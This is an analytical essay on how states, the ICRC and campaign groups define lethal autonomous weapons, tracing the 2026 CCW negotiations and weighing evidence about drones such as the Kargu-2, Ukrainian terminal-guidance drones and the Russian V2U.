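The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not necessarily want to ban every weapon that meets its definition. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a prohibition on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine, which has one of the simplest preset responses of any weapon.

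The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which may be a lawful target during that trip but could be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. A radar is much less likely to change its status.

The Phalanx attacks missiles and the Harpy attacks radars, so both could pass these tests. The Harpy might still fail another rule the ICRC supports, which forbids using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of its attacks as the law requires. That would be difficult if the Harpy spent nine hours over a city, because someone could park a mobile radar beside a hospital.

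### Would a narrow ban cost anything?

Under the Chinese and French definitions, a government could condemn the weapons described and sign a treaty against them without giving up anything in its arsenal. The British pledge against "fully autonomous" weapons had the same weakness for as long as it covered only machines that understood a commander's intent.

This objection is strongest against China's list, because an army would gain nothing from some of the characteristics. But the wording does not prove that China chose it for that reason. China argued that a weapon can be autonomous at some links in the killing chain without having indiscriminate effects, and that a general prohibition could therefore undermine countries' legitimate defence.

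China also cited the CCW's ban on blinding lasers as a model. States agreed to that ban in 1995, before such lasers had come into wide use, and banning a weapon before anyone fields it can be worthwhile. But armies could have used lasers to blind enemy gunners, whereas they would give up nothing useful by renouncing a gun that cannot tell its own side from the enemy.

A broad definition puts the Phalanx, one of the guns navies have long relied on to defend their ships, in the same category as a drone that hunts people. Naval powers would probably refuse to join a treaty that banned the whole category, or interpret it to exclude their guns.

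But the main advocates of a broad definition want to ban only some of the weapons it covers. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Under its proposals, as under the ICRC's, a well-supervised gun that fires only at missiles would remain legal.

A broad category can still lead to weak rules. If the same rules cover the gun and the tank hunter that searches a desert with its radio off, negotiators may loosen them to allow the gun, which may then allow the tank hunter too. The ICRC's limits on targets would not separate the two, because missiles and tanks are both military objects. Negotiators would also need rules on how long the weapon may search, how large an area it may cover and whether somebody can call it back.

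### The text of September 2026

From 2024 the CCW's expert group worked on a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. This definition was broad enough to include weapons whose target parameters an operator had set and weapons that people could use without killing anyone.

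Varella (2025) reported in *Make It or Break It*, for Reaching Critical Will, that in September 2025 delegations discussed a revised first section of the text and new ICRC wording on the weapons' critical functions. The word "identify" narrows the definition in the December version, because a weapon has to identify, select and engage targets alone, rather than only select and engage them. Suppose a person labels every hostile boat in a harbour and a drone chooses which ones to sink. The drone selects and engages its targets, but its maker could argue that it falls outside the definition because the person identified them.

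The group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. But the chair had proposed that evening to "stop the clock", and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

Before the adoption, in den Bosch stated how the group understood its definition. His remarks appear in a machine-generated United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had considered but did not adopt proposals to make the system's purpose or primary function decisive.

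On this reading, the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon even when its crew fires it by hand. Under the American directive, by contrast, how crews use a weapon can affect its category. The capability test makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the label by promising that an operator will always press the button. It is less clear how the test applies to a drone that could attack by itself only after a software update.

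The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". Delegates had debated whether to add "specific", and one thought it might make the text more precise. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that the people responsible for the attack had identified. If they specify only a class of targets and the system picks from it, the system is autonomous. This reading closely matches the American glossary of 2023. It includes the Harpy, because staff choose a class of radars and the drone finds one.

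The agreed definition is therefore much closer to the Red Cross's than to China's, although China joined the consensus and welcomed the report. Accepting the definition committed China to little, because it does not prohibit anything by itself. Türkiye said it considered the paragraph descriptive and not a constraint on future understandings. A state could accept the broad definition and still propose China's five characteristics when negotiators decide which weapons to ban.

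### How the text words the human role

A week after the adoption, in den Bosch summarised the report for a preparatory committee, whose debate appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people should exercise them. Some campaigners thought the wording had weakened during the talks. UNODA's (2026) programme includes a side event on 1 September about the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'", a reference to the phrase "meaningful human control".

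Türkiye read the text as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. It did not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" during every phase of a weapon's use. On this reading, a drone could dodge a missile or change its route on its own initiative. An officer might even satisfy the requirement for control over a Harpy by deciding when and where to launch it. Russia told the preparatory committee that each state should decide the specific forms and methods of control.

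Some late changes made the text less demanding. Robert in den Bosch explained several of them on 3 September (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He had deleted one paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other matters, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria regretted the deletion.

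In another paragraph, he thought it too difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon's use and expected effects, so the new wording requires only that the use and effects can be understood. A manufacturer might meet that standard with a good manual, even if the officer in charge had never read it. The ICRC wanted to restore the restriction to objects that are military by nature, which was already missing from the draft the chair circulated in July.

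France said it could accept the text and reminded the other delegations that it was not a treaty. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but it still considered the result a solid basis for negotiation.

### What the Review Conference decided

The expert group asked the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference to endorse its text and decide how the work should continue. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states had declared by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, binding on the states that joined it.

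The conference opened on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. States agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and to settle its legal force later, but the conference did not give them a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

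The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that states would decide at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal sessions were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Nakamitsu regretted that the procedural disputes had kept the Review Conference from reviewing how states were implementing the convention.

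The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. It pointed out that the month before, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly can act by majority vote, whereas a single state can block a decision in the CCW. Some observers and former officers therefore want governments to be ready to start a separate process. Its members could adopt a broad definition and strict limits without Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to join the treaty.

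## What drones in combat and trials have chosen for themselves, 2020 to 2026

During the Geneva talks, reports from Libya and Ukraine described drones that picked their own targets in battle. Most of these reports call a drone "autonomous" without explaining which decisions it made. To compare such a drone with the official definitions, a reader needs to know whether a person or the drone chose the target and the route, what the drone does when it loses its radio link, and whether a person could have stopped the attack. The reader also needs to know the writer's source, because a manufacturer's brochure and a captured circuit board support different conclusions.

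### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that flies up to a target and explodes. In the spring of 2020, Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish help, began driving Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

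Commentators then debated whether a machine had killed people on its own decision for the first time, which the Panel had not claimed. The "or" in the Panel's account leaves unclear which kind of drone made any particular attack, and the sentence about connectivity describes how the weapons had been programmed, not what they did on a given day. The Panel's wording could still be accurate even if pilots had steered every Kargu-2 by hand throughout the campaign.

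The Panel summed up the programming as "fire, forget and find". KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, said the phrase refers to a weapon that can guide itself once fired. That would include a missile that homes in on a truck its operator picked out. "Find" suggests that the weapon also searches for its own target, but the Panel did not explain whether it meant that.

A later passage on casualties caused further confusion. The Panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons together were defeating the Pantsir, a Russian-made air defence vehicle, and that "these suffered significant casualties". "These" refers to the Pantsir systems, but a news article that the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook took it to mean Haftar's forces in general. That reading makes the passage sound much more like a report of drones killing soldiers.

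The evidence is strongest on the Kargu-2's delivery. The Panel's job was to trace weapons, and it listed the Kargu-2 as a Turkish delivery that broke the embargo, identified on 27 May 2020. For its account of the fighting, the Panel gave one general list of sources, including confidential military contacts, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses and social media commentary. It did not link any of them to the claim about the Kargu-2. Its list of arms for the same side also includes a Harpy, which does choose its own radar to attack, but the account of the retreat does not name the Harpy.

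The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had good reason to play down what the drone could do, because the drone had just appeared in a UN report on illegal arms transfers. But STM had advertised the drone as having machine learning on board, and it had an equally good commercial reason to exaggerate.

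In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu accepted that the drone could select human targets by itself and that an operator could also fly it manually. He noted that the Panel had not said for certain that an unsupervised drone killed anyone. He considered the argument over a "first" killing misguided, because legality depends on whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians and whether its commander took precautions. He thought a commander could meet those duties without watching each attack, for example by using the drone only where no civilians are present.

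Nasu's analysis shows why it still matters whether a pilot or software chose the targets in Libya. The law forbids attacking soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender, and retreating troops include both. Software might recognise that a soldier has dropped his rifle, but a camera may not show that he is unconscious or has an internal injury. A pilot who chose each target could at least have looked for signs of injury or surrender, but if the software chose, the only protection for these soldiers was its training and the commander's choice of area.

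### Ukrainian drones that finish an attack

Both armies in Ukraine use first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS estimates that it takes three to six people to hit one target with one of these drones. They include the pilot, an operator who monitors sensor readings and jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

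Jamming or a hill can cut the radio link at any point, including just before impact. Terminal guidance is software that flies the last part of the attack without the pilot. Suppose a pilot marks a tank 600 metres away on the screen. The software records what that part of the picture looks like, finds it again in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. If jamming then cuts the pilot's video, a drone flying at 25 metres per second still needs 24 seconds to arrive, and a tank driving at 5 metres per second can move 120 metres in that time. The software has to correct for that movement without the pilot, who has already chosen the tank.

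Under the American directive this drone is semi-autonomous, because it attacks only the target its operator selected. This is so even though nobody can control it or call off the attack during its last 24 seconds, after the link is lost. It would also have satisfied the directive's 2012 rule on lost links. It shows very little system initiative, since the pilot starts the attack and the drone continues it.

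A drone that picks its own target can look almost identical from the ground to one that can only home in on a target its pilot has marked. Testers could tell the two apart on a range by jamming the link before the pilot marks anything. A drone that can only home in would have nothing to follow, so it would need a preset response, such as flying back the way it came. One that can pick a target would search its camera image for something that resembles a tank and dive at it.

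Some cases fall in between. If the marked tank drives behind a barn and two tanks come out on the other side, the software has to work out which one it was following. Following the wrong one would be a tracking error, much like a guided missile drifting onto the wrong vehicle. But if engineers have programmed the software to attack any tank it can find after losing the original, they have allowed it to select a target.

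CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* places most Ukrainian systems on the homing side of this line. It found that AI helped them recognise and track targets and navigate, including over the last stretch of an attack. They might operate without direct human control, but they typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. There may be exceptions, but it is hard to tell how many because Ukraine does not publicise most of its work on autonomy.

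### What recovered V2Us show

Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that the key feature of the V2U, a Russian attack drone, was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Russian forces were then using it actively on the Sumy front, in north-eastern Ukraine. Several outlets repeated the agency's sentence, but their articles do not independently confirm the claim.

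The agency had recovered drones to examine, and the hardware supports part of its account. The V2U carries a small Chinese computer with a processor module made by the American company NVIDIA, which can run image recognition software without a connection to a distant server. This hardware makes it possible for the drone to pick a target, but it does not show what the software had been trained to recognise, or whether the Russians allowed it to attack whatever it recognised. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* concluded that the drone could detect, identify and engage Ukrainian forces if its makers had trained the software well.

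To navigate, the V2U can compare what its camera sees with pictures stored on a 128-gigabyte drive, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). It also has a downward-pointing laser sensor, which may help it match the shape of the ground to a stored map. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* adds that the drone has only one satellite navigation module, probably because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite signals unreliable.

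Matching pictures gives a drone its position but not its route. A V2U could use this method to follow a route that Russian staff drew before launch or one that its own planner worked out, and its parts would look the same in both cases. The stored route seems more likely because it needs less software. Long War Journal also relays a report from the Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov that the Russians had begun training the V2U to dodge interceptor drones. If so, the V2U dodges on its own initiative, whether the manoeuvres are stored or produced by a learned policy.

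A person may still be able to intervene. The V2U has a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile carrier, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that operators can use it to take manual control. They can therefore stop an attack only where the drone has mobile coverage. If the Ukrainians switched off the local network, the operators would lose contact, but the drone could still navigate using its stored pictures.

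Observers disagree about how much the V2U chooses. One military commentator, quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*, compared the V2U's machine vision to a self-guiding warhead that steers the drone onto its target at the end of its flight. That could mean little more than the terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones. By contrast, Just Security, which dates the V2U to February 2025, wrote that the drone can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator involved.

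Readable software from a captured drone would be better evidence than the processor, because it could show which objects the drone looks for. A strike on a vehicle that arrived in the area after launch would also be better evidence, if investigators knew that no link was working at the time of the strike.

On the evidence so far, the three cases compare like this:

| | Kargu-2 in Libya | Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | V2U |
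|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target | Unknown | Normally a person | The drone, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
| Who chose the route | Unknown | The pilot, until the software takes over | Probably staff before launch, apart from reported evasive turns |
| What happens on lost link | The attack can continue, according to the Panel | The drone continues to the marked target | The drone reportedly continues its mission |
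| Whether a person could intervene | Yes in manual mode, otherwise unknown | Until the link fails | Where the mobile link works |
| Quality of the evidence | Good on delivery, poor on behaviour | Fair on normal practice, poor on exceptions | Good on parts, poor on target selection |

### Two statements from CSIS

*Defining Autonomy*, the 2026 CSIS paper that proposed extending the American definition to software, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", and that Russia has come closest with its "fully autonomous V2U". A few pages later, it states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". These apparently contradictory statements can both be true if "end-to-end" and "fully autonomous" mean different things.

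The paper says armed forces need drones that, once a person gives them a goal, plan their own route, navigate without satellites, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. "Edge" means that all of this happens on the drone rather than on a computer elsewhere. A drone does not qualify if people do any of these jobs for it.

The paper doesn't define "fully autonomous" separately. If it means what the directive calls an autonomous weapon, a drone only has to select and engage targets without further input. A V2U that follows a route drawn by staff, picks out a truck and dives at it would meet that definition. It would not have end-to-end autonomy, because it did not plan the route and may have had only one way to attack. On that reading, both of CSIS's statements are true if Ukrainian intelligence is right about the targets.

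"Fully autonomous" could also mean that a drone can complete its attack without a radio link. In that case, Russia might be fielding such systems even if the V2U only homes in on targets people chose. This definition would make the statements easier to reconcile, but it would also cover Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance and many ordinary missiles, so Russia would have no special lead.

The contradiction returns under other definitions. On the Pentagon's 2011 scale, a fully autonomous machine receives a goal and creates its own tasks, which is close to the capability CSIS says nobody has fielded. On the US Air Force's 2015 scale, full autonomy means that a person cannot intervene in the function, so a V2U with a working SIM card would not qualify.

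CSIS's claim that no one has end-to-end autonomy fits the public evidence better than its claim about Russia. But the paper's argument depends more on the claim about Russia, because CSIS warns that deliberation will not let the United States learn as fast as Russia does. If the V2U mostly homes in on targets that people picked, Russia is learning more about navigation under jamming than about machines that choose targets. That would still be useful to Russia, but it would weaken CSIS's comparison of the two countries.

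### Controlling the intent

People would do little more than set goals for a drone with end-to-end autonomy. In 2026 the Ukrainian government's newspaper, Uriadovyi Kurier, reported a new principle that sounds similar, in which a person controls the intent rather than each action. The newspaper wrote that machines were already making split-second decisions about manoeuvre, attack and evasion, and asked the Ukrainian weapons specialist Bohdan Dolintse to explain.

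Dolintse's explanation was more modest than the newspaper's introduction. He described tactical autonomy as a combat system's ability to analyse its situation and act within a defined set of rules or a strategy, with people deciding the rules and limits. His example for drones was AI that guides the weapon onto its target when jamming has cut off the operator. He expected pilots to eventually become mission managers who assign tasks, but said today's first-person-view drones still depend critically on their pilots' skill.

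Dolintse uses "intent" differently from British doctrine, which expected the machine to understand it. He requires only that a person set the rules under which the machine acts, so a drone that attacks armoured vehicles inside a marked area would meet his requirement but not the British one. If mission managers still assign its tasks, the drone would not reach the top level of the Pentagon's 2011 scale either.

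The principle also leaves open who chooses the target. A commander's intent might be "destroy that tank", which leaves the drone only the steering, or "stop supplies reaching the village", which could leave it nearly every decision. The risk of error differs greatly between the two. Dolintse thought existing software could distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones with reasonable accuracy, but was still mostly worse than a person when vehicles were camouflaged. He also worried that an enemy could feed false data to a drone's sensors. The drone would then attack the wrong thing even though the commander's intent had not changed.

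It is doubtful that the principle is official. The newspaper attributes it to the country's "Military Doctrine", but does not quote the document or give a date or section number. In his answer about the principle, Dolintse discusses pilots and their training, and cites no official text. A government newspaper is some evidence of how officials want to present the war, but unless the passage is found, there is no good basis for calling the principle Ukrainian doctrine.

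### American trials in 2026

American soldiers have tried many drones in 2026, but the public accounts contain few findings about what the drones decided. The clearest example is Project Sandhills 2.0, an August exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the exercise tested whether uncrewed systems could help troops break through obstacles such as minefields more safely.

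The Army used several kinds of machine on the same problem, including autonomous trucks, robots carrying breaching equipment, drone swarms, mine detectors and defences against enemy drones. Soldiers planned the flight routes and operated small Bumblebee V2 drones. A gun turret for stopping enemy drones used a "human-authorized effector", meaning that a person had to approve the use of the weapon. The older term for this is management by consent.

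People made both of the decisions that Oliverio describes. Soldiers chose the routes, and a person authorised the turret. Oliverio does not say what the drones would have done after losing their links, or how much the swarms and trucks worked out for themselves. A truck may have found its own way round a crater, for example, which would be system initiative even though nobody gave it a choice of missions.

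The exercise's reported results were feedback from soldiers and companies. They include no figures for how many obstacles the machines cleared, how often a person had to step in, or how the same unit performed without the machines. The exercise may have taught the Army a great deal about which equipment soldiers found useful, but its reported results are not evidence that the machines made good decisions, or that they made many decisions at all.

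The Army could get firmer results if the organisers cut the radio link without warning the operators, moved an obstacle after the soldiers had planned their routes, and recorded every action that a machine started without an order. Experienced soldiers could then judge which of those actions were sensible. If the machines only stopped and waited, the trial would show that they depended on preset responses.

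In May 2026 the Army held Operation Jailbreak at Fort Carson, Colorado, where it asked defence companies to make their systems exchange data through open interfaces. CSIS calls it a hackathon and considers it a step in the right direction but only a patch. Connecting a drone to more sensors gives its software more information, but not necessarily more authority to act on it.

A larger test of breaching machines is due in early 2027. In July 2026 the Army selected four companies to build prototypes that can clear complex obstacles and minefields under fire, using what it calls "beyond-line-of-sight autonomous control". This could mean that the machine plans its own path through a minefield, or that it handles the steering while a soldier out of sight sends it instructions over a long-range link. Jamming would stop a machine that depends on the link, but might not stop one that plans its own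 path.

Oliverio also reports an argument by two retired soldiers, Colonel Dave Rowland and Command Sergeant Major Brian Hester, that autonomy matters little until a brigade has enough autonomous systems doing enough jobs to change how it fights. They imagine some machines going ahead of the troops to find enemy positions and usable routes, and others carrying supplies through exposed areas.

If Rowland and Hester are right, the number of machines may matter more than how much each one decides. Two hundred supply trucks following stored routes could let a brigade keep fighting under fire without any truck choosing a course of action. A single drone with an excellent planner might make no difference to the brigade. An army could therefore consider itself much more "autonomous" while every machine it owned was still automated by most definitions.

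### Project Agincourt

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). None of the project's published wording appears to define autonomy. A June memorandum, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), created the office that leads the project and gave it authority over most "unmanned and autonomous systems" without defining the difference between the two adjectives. The memorandum also requires the office to coordinate with the Pentagon's policy chief on any revision of autonomy policy, so the office could help write a definition. The National Law Review's summary of Hegseth's September memorandum covers investment, staffing and purchasing, and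 describes the command as still only a proposal. In October the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. A cheap drone with a skilled pilot could do very well by that standard without choosing anything for itself. The mission statement that Vincent obtained does not define autonomy either, so the command would have to rely on Directive 3000.09, which covers only armed systems.
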